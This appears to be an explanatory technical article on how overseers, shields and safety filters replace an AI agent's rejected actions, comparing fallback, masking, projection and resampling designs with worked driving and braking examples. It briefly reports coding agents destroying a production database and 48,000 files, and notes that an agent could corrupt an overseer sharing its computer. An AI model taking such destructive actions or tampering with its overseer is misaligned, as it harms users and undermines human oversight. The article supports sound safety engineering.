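# Designing minimal interventions when an overseer overrides an AI's action

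## What happens when an overseer overrides an action

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as steering a car, flying a drone or running commands on a computer. Many agents work under an overseer, which is a program, a second model or a person that checks each action before it takes effect. When the overseer rejects an action, something else has to happen in its place, even if only a pause. An override happens whenever the overseer causes a different action to run from the one the agent chose. There are several ways to pick the substitute, and the method affects how well the task goes, what a learning agent learns, and what the agent then has reason to do.

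Control engineers have used this arrangement for decades. One well-known form, the Simplex architecture, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, developed a similar device called a shield. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) showed how to generate this small component, which corrects the output of a hardware design too complex to verify "only if necessary, and as little as possible". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error.

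The same problem now arises for language models that call tools. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nobody can step in that quickly, so a useful check has to come before the command runs. A person could approve every command, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Automated overseers are taking over these approvals, and their designers have to decide what happens after a rejection.

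### The oversight loop

For example, an agent might be driving a car towards a wall. At each step, it observes the state, which here is the car's speed and distance from the wall, and proposes an action, such as "keep this speed". The overseer checks the proposal against the state and either allows it or substitutes another action, such as "brake". The car then carries out the allowed or substituted action, called the executed action, which produces the next state. During training, the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step.

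An agent in state s proposes an action a, the overseer computes the executed action ã = η(s, a), and the world returns a next state s′ and a reward r. If the overseer has no objection, ã = a. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the same scheme for aircraft and spacecraft, calling a the "desired" input and ã the "actual" input. They point out that the agent can also be a human pilot.

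For a coding agent, the state is the contents of the disk plus the conversation so far. The proposed action is a tool call, such as a command that deletes a folder. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the overseer is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It checks each tool call for actions such as mass file deletion before the call runs. If the classifier blocks the command, the files stay where they are and the agent has to do something else. The agent receives rewards during training, but not in everyday use.

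### Policy, reward and value

Most of the evidence on overrides, and the vocabulary for describing them, comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Researchers write it π(a | s). Because an action can pay off later, the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

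V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards.

The usual model of the world is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It is a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ) of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function and a discount factor. To the agent, an overseer looks like part of the world. The agent chooses a, the action carried out after any correction is η(s, a), and the next state follows the probabilities P(s′ | s, η(s, a)). As long as the overseer's corrections stay fixed over time, agent and overseer together still face a Markov decision process. For that reason, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, learning algorithms that converge without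 a shield also converge with one.

After an override, it is less obvious whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one that was executed. The policy chose the proposed action, but the environment responded only to the executed one. On-policy algorithms update the policy from actions that the current policy chose, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen by other sources, such as an older version of the policy or a different controller. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) expect records of the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and records of the executed action to suit off-policy ones.

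### The safe action set

An action that does no immediate harm can still be unsafe if it leads to a state where harm can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set (states in which nothing has gone wrong) from the safe set (states from which the controller can keep anything from ever going wrong).

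In their car model, let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. Full braking then stops the car within v²/2 metres, so the car is in the safe set exactly when v² ≤ 2d.

If the car is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and the overseer checks once a second, the state is safe because the square of the speed, 16, is no more than twice the distance, 20. If the car coasts for one second, it ends up 6 metres away at the same speed, and even full braking can't stop it in time, since 16 is more than 12. If it brakes fully for that second, it ends up 6.5 metres away at 3 metres per second, which is safe because 9 is less than 13. The same calculation for the braking levels in between gives a threshold of about 0.47, so the safe action set in this state is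 every level from about 0.47 to 1. In general, the safe action set contains the actions after which the system can still stay safe indefinitely. If the system starts in a safe state and executes only actions from this set, every state it reaches also has a safe action.

If the number of states is finite, a program can find the safe ones by working backwards. It starts with the set of states that are violations, adds every state from which the environment can force the system into this set whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The remaining states are safe. Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds while up to 2 litres flow in per second. Their shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though there is still room. If no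 action rules out a violation, a designer can instead count an action as safe when the probability of a violation within a certain number of steps is below a threshold.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the full set of safe actions from the *provably* safe ones, which the checking procedure can verify. In practice, overseers work with this smaller set. A sound check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject some safe ones, so some overrides are unnecessary. All of this depends on the model of the world being right.

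Coding agents have no equivalent of v² ≤ 2d. The classifier in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Irreversibility is a reasonable stand-in for "no later action can repair this", but judging it requires knowing what a command will actually do. A Windows junction, for instance, is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a command that names one folder can affect files elsewhere. Junctions caused the loss described in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

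### Checking before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice of action. A shield placed before the choice gives the agent a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the agent picks from that list. A shield placed after the choice checks the action the agent picked and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

If the overseer checks actions before the agent chooses, the agent still makes the decision, but the overseer has to judge every available action and the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden ones. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this by wrapping the training environment so that the agent receives a yes-or-no mask over its actions at every step. A check after the choice requires judging only one action, and it also works on an agent that has finished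 learning and has no information about the overseer. Claude Code's classifier checks each call after the model has produced it, because coding agents write their commands as free text and nobody can list all the possible commands in advance.

Strictly speaking, a check before the agent chooses an action never produces an override, because the proposed and executed actions are always the same. The check still changes what the agent does, but a designer who counts only overrides will record zero, however much it restricts the agent.

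### Four designs

Suppose that the agent in the car 10 metres from the wall wants to coast.

- Under a fallback policy, a trusted and usually cautious controller takes over when the overseer rejects the agent's action. If that controller always brakes as hard as it can, the car brakes at level 1.
- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Coasting is not on offer, and the agent picks some level between 0.47 and 1.
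- Projection replaces the unsafe action with the safe action closest to it, under some measure of distance. The car brakes at 0.47.
- The overseer can also take the agent's own next choice, either from a ranking that the agent supplies (ranked alternatives) or by asking it to choose again (resampling). If the agent's second choice is 0.3 and its third is 0.6, the car brakes at 0.6.

All four keep the car from hitting the wall, and they can all use the same check. Real systems also mix them. After a block, Claude Code's agent looks for another approach, which is resampling. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so a person becomes the overseer again.

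### When to intervene and what to execute instead

When an overseer should step in and what should run once it does are separate questions, though discussions of overrides often conflate them. Control theorists assign them to separate parts of a safety filter, their name for an overseer that changes actions only when safety requires it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three components: a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that produces the executed action. The monitor determines when the filter steps in, and the other two components determine what runs.

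An example from Bloem and colleagues shows that knowing an action must be overridden doesn't determine what should replace it. A controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road, and the two roads must never have green at the same time. If the controller outputs two greens, the shield must change the output, but it can safely give green to the highway alone, to the farm road alone, or to neither. The basic after-the-choice shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. That is enough to prove safety, but the action may be a poor choice for the task itself, such as driving a car.

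The timing of an override can also cause problems. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield which waits until the agent is about to do something unsafe can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. A late override may also have to be drastic. In May 2016 the pilot of an F-16 fainted in a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the automatic system waited until a collision with the ground was imminent, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That override was rare and very large, whereas the system that Cao, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) intervenes earlier and more gently, by blending the agent's action with a safe one and giving the safe one more weight as risk grows.

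Comparisons can easily confuse the effect of when a filter intervenes with the effect of what it substitutes. Wang and colleagues contrast filters that switch to a fallback at the boundary of the safe set, which can produce jerky motion, with filters that compute the closest acceptable control at every cycle, which move more smoothly. Because these filters also differ in timing, the smoother motion does not by itself show that the closest action is the better replacement. The main question for override design is what to execute instead, and a fair test would compare substitutes while using the same check to decide when to intervene.

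### Four criteria

The most obvious basis for choosing a substitute action is task performance, meaning how much reward the agent still earns, or how many tasks it still completes, with the overseer in place. Full braking in the example above is safe, but a car that brakes fully whenever an action is rejected will take a long time to reach its destination.

The remaining criteria concern agents that learn or otherwise respond to being overridden. Distortion of the learner is how far overrides shift the agent's experience, and so its eventual policy, from what they would have been if the agent had chosen among safe actions itself. Projection, for example, replaces any braking level that is too weak with 0.47. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent then explores the edge of the safe action set far more than the interior.

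Overrides can hurt or help learning dynamics, meaning how fast and how steadily training proceeds. Cao and colleagues observe that when a fixed fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, and the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next override. But in a simulated delivery task in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where a drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it, the agent with a shield learned the task in a fraction of the time that the agent without one needed.

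The agent's incentives depend on how the overseer responds to its behavior. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a training rule for an agent whose unsafe proposals are replaced with safe actions by a shield. The rule credits each unsafe proposal with the reward its safe substitute earned. The agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, since proposing them carries no penalty, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Punishing unsafe proposals gives the agent a reason to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that the final policy would be free of them, so the shield has to stay in that case too.

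## Five ways to measure how small an override is

Designers generally want an overseer to interfere as little as possible, but an override can be small in one respect and large in another. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests replacing an unsafe action with either a similar action or the agent's second choice. These can be quite different. If an agent driving a car chooses to overtake a lorry on the right and that side is blocked, the most similar safe action may be to stay behind the lorry, while the agent's second choice may be to overtake on the left.

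There are at least five ways to measure the size of an override:

- The override rate is the share of steps on which the overseer changes the action.
- The distance is how far the executed action lies from the proposed one. For a braking level this is a simple difference. For a set of on/off signals it can be the number of signals that changed, known as the Hamming distance.
- The divergence is how much the overseer changes the probabilities with which the various actions run.
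- The value loss is how much expected return the agent gives up because of the overseer.
- The duration is how many steps in a row the overseer keeps control before the agent's own actions take effect again.

The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the probability that the agent proposes action a, and q(a) is the probability that a is the action executed, then

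D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the overseer changes nothing and large if the agent would rarely have chosen the executed actions. The order of p and q matters because D(p‖q) is infinite whenever the overseer rules out an action that the agent sometimes proposes, so we can't use it to compare safe designs.

### A worked example

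Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and each action is a choice of lane, numbered relative to the current one. Lane −2 is the hard shoulder, where the car would stop. The two lanes on the right are the fastest, but other cars are in the way. The values below measure only progress on the journey, not danger.

| Action | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the agent's policy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
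| Value | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Safe? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The agent proposes an unsafe lane 70% of the time. A fallback policy that always pulls over moves all of that probability to lane −2. Projection moves it to lane 0, the nearest safe lane. If the overseer takes the agent's best safe alternative by value, it moves to lane −1. Masking removes the two unsafe lanes and scales up the other probabilities so they sum to 1. Resampling has the agent draw again until it gets a safe lane, which gives the same probabilities as masking.

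| Design | Runs −2 | Runs −1 | Runs 0 | Override rate | Mean distance | Divergence (nats) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 2.03 | 1.4 |
| Projection | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.1 | 2.03 | 4.2 |
| Ranked choice | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 5.6 |
| Resampling | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 4.7 |
| Masking | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.7 |

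The override rate is the same for every design that checks after the choice, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Projection moves the car the least, but it has the same divergence as pulling over, the highest in the table. This is because it makes the car stay behind the lorry 75% of the time, when the agent would have chosen that only 5% of the time. Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't depend on how close two actions are. The agent was equally unlikely to choose lane 0 and the hard shoulder, so sending the car to either counts as an equally large change.

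Ranked choice keeps the most value. The expected value without an overseer would be 7.4. Ranked choice lowers it by 1.8, masking by 2.7, projection by 3.2 and the fallback by 6.0. Any overseer that leaves safe proposals alone must lower it by at least 1.8 here, because the best safe lane is worth only 6.

Projection always gives the smallest distance, by definition, and ranked choice always gives the highest value for the step if the agent's value estimates are right. But the order of the other designs depends on the numbers in this example. If the agent had usually preferred lane 0 among the safe lanes, projection would also have had a low divergence.

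The table has no column for duration because the example lasts only one step. A fallback controller that keeps control for ten steps after each rejection would have the same figures here as one that hands back control at once.

### Why conditioning on safety minimises the divergence

In probability theory, restricting a distribution to some outcomes and rescaling it is called conditioning. Masking conditions the agent's policy on the action being safe. Let P be the total probability of the safe actions, which is 0.30 in the example, and let p_safe(a) = p(a)/P be the conditioned policy. For any way q of choosing among safe actions, replacing p(a) with P · p_safe(a) in the definition gives

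D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_safe) + ln(1/P)

The overseer can't change the last term, which depends only on how often the agent proposes something safe. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p_safe. Conditioning therefore has the smallest possible divergence, ln(1/0.30) or 1.20 nats. Ranked choice is 0.15 nats above this minimum, and projection and the fallback are each 0.83 nats above it.

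Conditioning multiplies the probability of every safe action by the same factor, here 1/0.30, so the agent still prefers lane −1 to lane 0 by four to one. Resampling has the same effect. A safe lane a can come up on the first draw, on the second after one rejection, and so on, so its total probability is p(a)(1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = p(a)/0.30.

The minimum divergence rises as the agent becomes more likely to propose unsafe actions. If it proposed them 99% of the time, the minimum would be 4.6 nats.

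The same reasoning applies to whole sequences of actions. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) look for a distribution over future controls that balances a penalty for danger against divergence from an initial distribution. If the penalty were infinite for every unsafe sequence, the solution would be the initial distribution conditioned on safety. Their penalty is finite, so dangerous sequences become rare but remain possible. They use the result to search for safe ways to continue after the proposed action. The search helps them decide whether to override that action and gives the filter a backup plan to follow if it has to override a later one.

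### The conflict in practice

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar conflict in a simulated car that had to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. When the shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may be available, so the paper compared rules for choosing among them. Compared with a random choice, choosing replacements to keep interventions rare reduced their number by 15.3% but raised the car's driving penalty by 3.7%. Choosing replacements to keep the penalty low reduced it by 5.3% but led to 29.1% more interventions, probably because a car that follows closely spends more time near the point where the shield has to act.

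The agent and the shield's safety test were the same in each case, so these differences come from the choice of replacement. The override rate over a whole drive therefore depends partly on what the overseer does when it intervenes, even though the rate was identical for all the after-the-choice designs in the single step above.

Frequency can also conflict with distance. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for human drivers in motorsport, designed to change their inputs as little as possible. According to Princeton's AI blog, this filter nudges drivers early, which led to smoother inputs and higher reported satisfaction than a filter that waited for an emergency. Waiting avoids some overrides, but the remaining ones have to be larger, and drivers seem to mind large overrides more than frequent small ones.

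### Shields that deviate as little as possible

Formal definitions of a minimal override usually fix one or two of the five measures and leave the rest open. Bloem and colleagues define minimum interference with two distances. The first is how far the shield's outputs differ from those of the hardware design it protects, and it grows at every step where they differ. The second is how badly the design's own outputs break the specification. A shield is optimal if its outputs always meet the specification and the first distance never exceeds the second.

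An optimal shield therefore can't act early. As long as the design might still avoid a violation, the violation distance might turn out to be zero, and the shield can't undo a departure it has already made.

The definition works with many distances. The version Bloem and colleagues built, the k-stabilizing shield, limits how long an override lasts. Once a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may depart from the design's outputs for at most k steps in a row, including the current one.

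They tested it on the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Both roads must show red before the green light passes from one to the other, but a bug made the controller switch straight from green on the farm road to green on the highway. The shield could safely respond in two ways:

- It could show red to both roads for one step. The controller's next output, green for the highway, would then be legal, and the shield could hand back control.
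- It could leave the farm road green for one more step. The controller's next output would then break the same rule again, and the shield would have to override it a second time.

A shield with k = 1 has to choose red for both roads, whereas one with k = 2 may do either.

After a violation, the shield also has to infer which output the controller intended. Bloem and colleagues have it assume the controller intended one of the legal outputs and track all of them until later outputs show which one. Otherwise, a wrong guess could make the shield override reasonable outputs.

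The limit on duration treats changing one signal within the k steps the same as changing all of them. If the controller violates the specification again within those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that still enforces the specification but no longer limits the shield's departures. For some specifications, no finite k works. Suppose a controller must choose one of two modes at the start and stay in it forever, and its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a mode, and if the controller then continues in the other one, the shield must override it forever because of a single mistake.

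A short override can also have effects that outlast it. In another test by Bloem and colleagues, the shield protected an arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter tried to start a burst of four transfers too early, and the shield blocked it by changing one output, a deviation of one step by the shield's measure. But the arbiter carried on as if the burst had begun and started nothing new until the time for four transfers had passed.

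Later shields minimise the number of changed signals directly. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2019) compares several types of shield on one requirement. Its example is a drone that enters enemy airspace and must stay hidden until it reaches its target within a time limit. Pandya and Wakankar fed the shields random inputs and calculated how often each one left the outputs unchanged. They also calculated the largest number of consecutive steps on which a shield could change outputs that already met the requirement.

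| Rule for the shield | Steps left unchanged | Longest run of unneeded changes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 steps to recover (k = 3) | 60% | 3 |
| At most 1 step to recover (k = 1) | 71% | 1 |
| Fewest changed signals at each step | 83% | 0 |
| Fewest expected changes, looking 10 steps ahead | 86% | 0 |

A tight limit on duration therefore didn't give the lowest override rate. Looking ahead helped because the output with the fewest changes now can force more changes later. For a given look-ahead, the shields that already minimised changes were identical with or without a limit on duration. Pandya and Wakankar note that theory doesn't guarantee this, and the comparison covers only one requirement. Counting changed signals also treats every signal as equally important and ignores how well the system does its job.

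### Shields that pay for interfering

Quantitative shields bring task performance into the definition. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield for traffic lights that minimises two costs. One is for poor performance, such as long waiting times for the cars in a city. The other is for interference, and in the simplest case it is 1 for every changed action and 0 otherwise. A designer can combine them with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

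total cost = λ · (interference cost) + (1 − λ) · (performance cost)

With λ = 1, interfering never improves the shield's objective, and with λ = 0, the shield ignores the agent's chosen action. The interference cost can also reflect duration. For example, a designer might set it to 1 for the first change and 2 for each change that directly follows another, which penalizes long takeovers heavily.

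A shield of this kind may override a safe action. In the lane example, suppose that the overseer still blocks the unsafe lanes but now loses 3 points for each change. When the agent proposes the hard shoulder, moving it to lane −1 gains 6 points, so the overseer makes the change. When the agent proposes lane 0, the gain would be only 2, so the overseer allows it. The override rate rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and the expected value from 5.6 to 5.9.

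This can be useful when an agent meets conditions that its designers didn't foresee, such as unusually heavy traffic in one direction. But someone has to decide how many minutes of waiting justify one changed action, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the weight on performance is high enough, the overseer effectively becomes a second controller. Safety also needs a separate rule, because a shield that weighs collisions against waiting time could allow a small risk of collision to shorten queues.

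### The least-restrictive filter

Control theorists have a stricter idea of when an overseer may act. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give a formal definition of a least-restrictive filter, which they credit to Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*. It starts from the largest possible safe set, and it counts an action as safe if the action is certain to keep the system inside that set. A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and it is least restrictive if it meets two conditions in every state of the set:

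1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Using the largest set avoids unnecessary overrides. For the car approaching a wall, this set consists of the states with v² ≤ 2d. An overseer could use v² ≤ d instead and still keep the car safe, because half of the available braking would be enough to stay within this smaller set. But at 10 metres from the wall it would limit the car to 3.2 metres per second instead of 4.5, so it would override many harmless actions.

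In any given state, a least-restrictive filter has the lowest possible override rate for an overseer that blocks every unsafe action. The definition doesn't specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one. In the lane example, the fallback, projection, ranked choice and resampling all meet both conditions, but their expected values range from 1.4 to 5.6. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained under any such filter can eventually do as well as the best safe policy, but an agent that has finished learning can't adjust to the replacements it gets.

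Some papers use "least-restrictive" for filters with one particular replacement action. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), a least-restrictive filter uses a safety value that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The proposed action runs while the value is positive. At zero, the filter switches to the action that is best for safety, which makes it a fallback design. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a "smooth" version that steps in at the same point but picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Since the timing is the same, the smoother control comes from the choice of replacement.

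For complex systems, the largest safe set is often too hard to compute, so Park and colleagues use a looser standard, ε-restrictiveness. Their filter samples many possible continuations from the state the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if at least one continuation is safe, and otherwise runs the next step of a safe plan it stored earlier. An override is ε-restrictive if the chance of drawing a safe continuation was at most ε, and ε = 0 corresponds to the least-restrictive case.

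More samples make unnecessary overrides less likely. If 5% of continuations are safe, the chance that 100 independent samples include none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. However, the standard depends on how the filter draws its samples. If the only safe way out is an unusual manoeuvre that the sampler almost never draws, the filter can override the agent and still count as barely restrictive. The stored plan may also be very different from what the agent proposed.

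*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) notes that a given safety specification has only one most permissive set of rules about what an agent may do. It describes choosing the best replacement action as still an open problem in shield synthesis.

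## Handing control to a fallback policy

The simplest way to choose a replacement action is to set a fallback policy in advance, such as full braking in a car. The overseer then only needs to determine whether that policy can still keep the system safe, rather than identify every safe action.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture works this way, following a principle Lui Sha calls "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates it with two sorting programs, one fast but too complicated to verify and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first and may only reorder the items in the list. A simple test then checks whether the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct however badly the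 fast program behaves.

A command that steers an aircraft is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks the state that the command would lead to:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The overseer predicts the state one step later if that action runs.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the agent's action runs.
4. If not, the fallback takes over now, while it still can.

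Under this rule, the system allows a poor command as long as it can recover from it, which Sha calls the "benefit of doubt". Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

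The agent must not be able to corrupt the overseer or the fallback, and the fallback must always run on time. An agent that can run commands on the same computer as its overseer may break the first condition.

### The recoverability check

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, shows how to do the check by simulation while the system is running. The method needs a set of resting states in which the fallback can keep the system safe forever, such as a car at a standstill or a quadcopter hovering in place. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from it, reaches a resting state within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. Writing f(s, a) for the state that follows s after action a, and b(s) for the fallback's action, the executed action is

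η(s, a) = a if f(s, a) is recoverable, and b(s) otherwise.

The overseer simulates one step of the agent followed by up to N steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the whole path is safe and ends at rest. The path must end at rest because a car can go N steps without crashing and still be moving too fast to avoid a crash afterward.

Bastani proves that a system starting at rest in a safe place stays safe under this rule. Suppose the current state is recoverable. The agent's action runs only if it passes the check, so the next state is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback's action runs and the system follows a path that leads safely to rest, so the next state is recoverable too. The proof works for any agent, but it assumes that the simulation predicts the system's movements exactly.

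The overseer needs only one safe behaviour for the current state, and it can wait to intervene until the last step at which that behaviour still works. It also doesn't have to compute the safe set in advance, which is often impossible for a system with many variables. If the simulation takes too long, the overseer can reject the action, because the fallback still works from the current state.

A better fallback gives the agent more freedom. If the fallback could only keep a robot at rest, no moving state would be recoverable and the robot could never start moving. Bastani therefore adds a recovery policy that brings the robot to rest, and suggests training it by reinforcement learning if there is no obvious choice. A designer can also supply several fallbacks and allow an action if any of them would work. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions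 considers nine manoeuvres.

Hobbs and colleagues note that simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run, and that a path can leave the safe region between sampled points. Researchers have adapted the check for uncertain predictions. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to systems with random behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) covers the case where the overseer must learn from data how the system moves. Its method tracks a region of likely states instead of a single path, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

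### A braking example

Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 45 metres ahead. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, each step lasts half a second, and the agent always proposes to keep the current speed. The fallback is full braking, which stops a car with speed v in v²/(2 · 5) metres, or 40 metres at the car's current speed.

If the car kept its speed for one step, it would travel 10 metres and have 35 left. It would need 40 metres to stop, so the overseer rejects the proposal and brakes.

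| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Left after one step at this speed (m) | Needed to stop from this speed (m) | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 45 | 35 | 40 | full braking |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 35.6 | 26.9 | 30.6 | full braking |
| 1 | 15 | 27.5 | 20 | 22.5 | full braking |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 15.6 | full braking |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | keep speed |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | full braking |

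The car starts with 5 metres more than it needs to stop. Full braking doesn't change this margin, because the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount. Keeping the same speed v for a step uses up 0.5v metres of the margin, so the agent's proposal passes only when v is at most 10 metres per second. The fallback therefore keeps control until the car has slowed to that speed.

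The agent then controls the car for one step, which uses up the whole margin. The fallback takes over again and brakes for four more steps until the car stops right at the obstacle. Overall, the overseer overrides eight of the nine steps. A real design would include a buffer. It might also brake more gently, which would have been enough at first, but this fallback has only one setting.

### Using a learned safety value instead

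The overseer can also do the check with a safety value, which measures how close the system would come to failure if it took a given action and then acted as safely as possible. In the braking example, full braking has a value of +5 because the car would stop 5 metres short of the obstacle. Keeping speed has a value of −5 because the car would then need 5 metres more than it has to stop. The overseer allows actions whose value is zero or higher.

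For complex systems, nobody can calculate these values exactly, so designers train a neural network to estimate them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this for robots that compete with each other. It simultaneously trains a fallback policy, an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, and a network that estimates safety values. In one task, a touchdown game, the robot observes 62 numbers and controls 12.

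Evaluating a network takes one calculation instead of a long simulation. A safety value can also permit more actions than a simulated fallback, because it describes the safest possible behaviour rather than one fixed manoeuvre. But the estimate can be wrong, especially in situations unlike the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by building the model's uncertainty into the learned safety margin.

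Learning the fallback is safer than learning the check. A poor learned fallback will fail in the simulation, and the overseer will reject more of the agent's actions than necessary, but if a learned check is too optimistic, the overseer will let an unsafe action through.

### When to hand back control

In the original Simplex design, an agent that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed switched off until someone turned it back on (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). That makes sense if a rejected action means the controller is broken, but a learning agent may make one mistake and be useful again a second later.

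Bastani's method returns control to the agent as soon as the agent's proposal passes the check. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design. In a latched design, the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. For instance, the automatic system that rescued the F-16 pilot keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

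Unlatched designs can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Chatter can wear out moving parts and make a ride unpleasant. An agent unaware of the overseer may also keep trying the same unsafe action, triggering one override after another, as Oh and colleagues point out.

Phan and colleagues avoid this by making it harder for the agent to regain control than to keep it. One of their rules simulates the agent for several steps and returns control only if the agent wouldn't trigger another override during those steps. The other returns control only when the system is some distance from the point where the fallback would take over.

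They used the second rule for a small simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the agent's next action would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. It returns control only when that distance is at least 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed.

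The rover's fallback brakes, turns to a randomly chosen safe direction and drives away until there is enough room to meet the condition for returning control. If it only braked, the rover would stop too close to the obstacle to meet that condition and would be stuck. These overrides were rare but long by the measures of the previous section. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in each of those.

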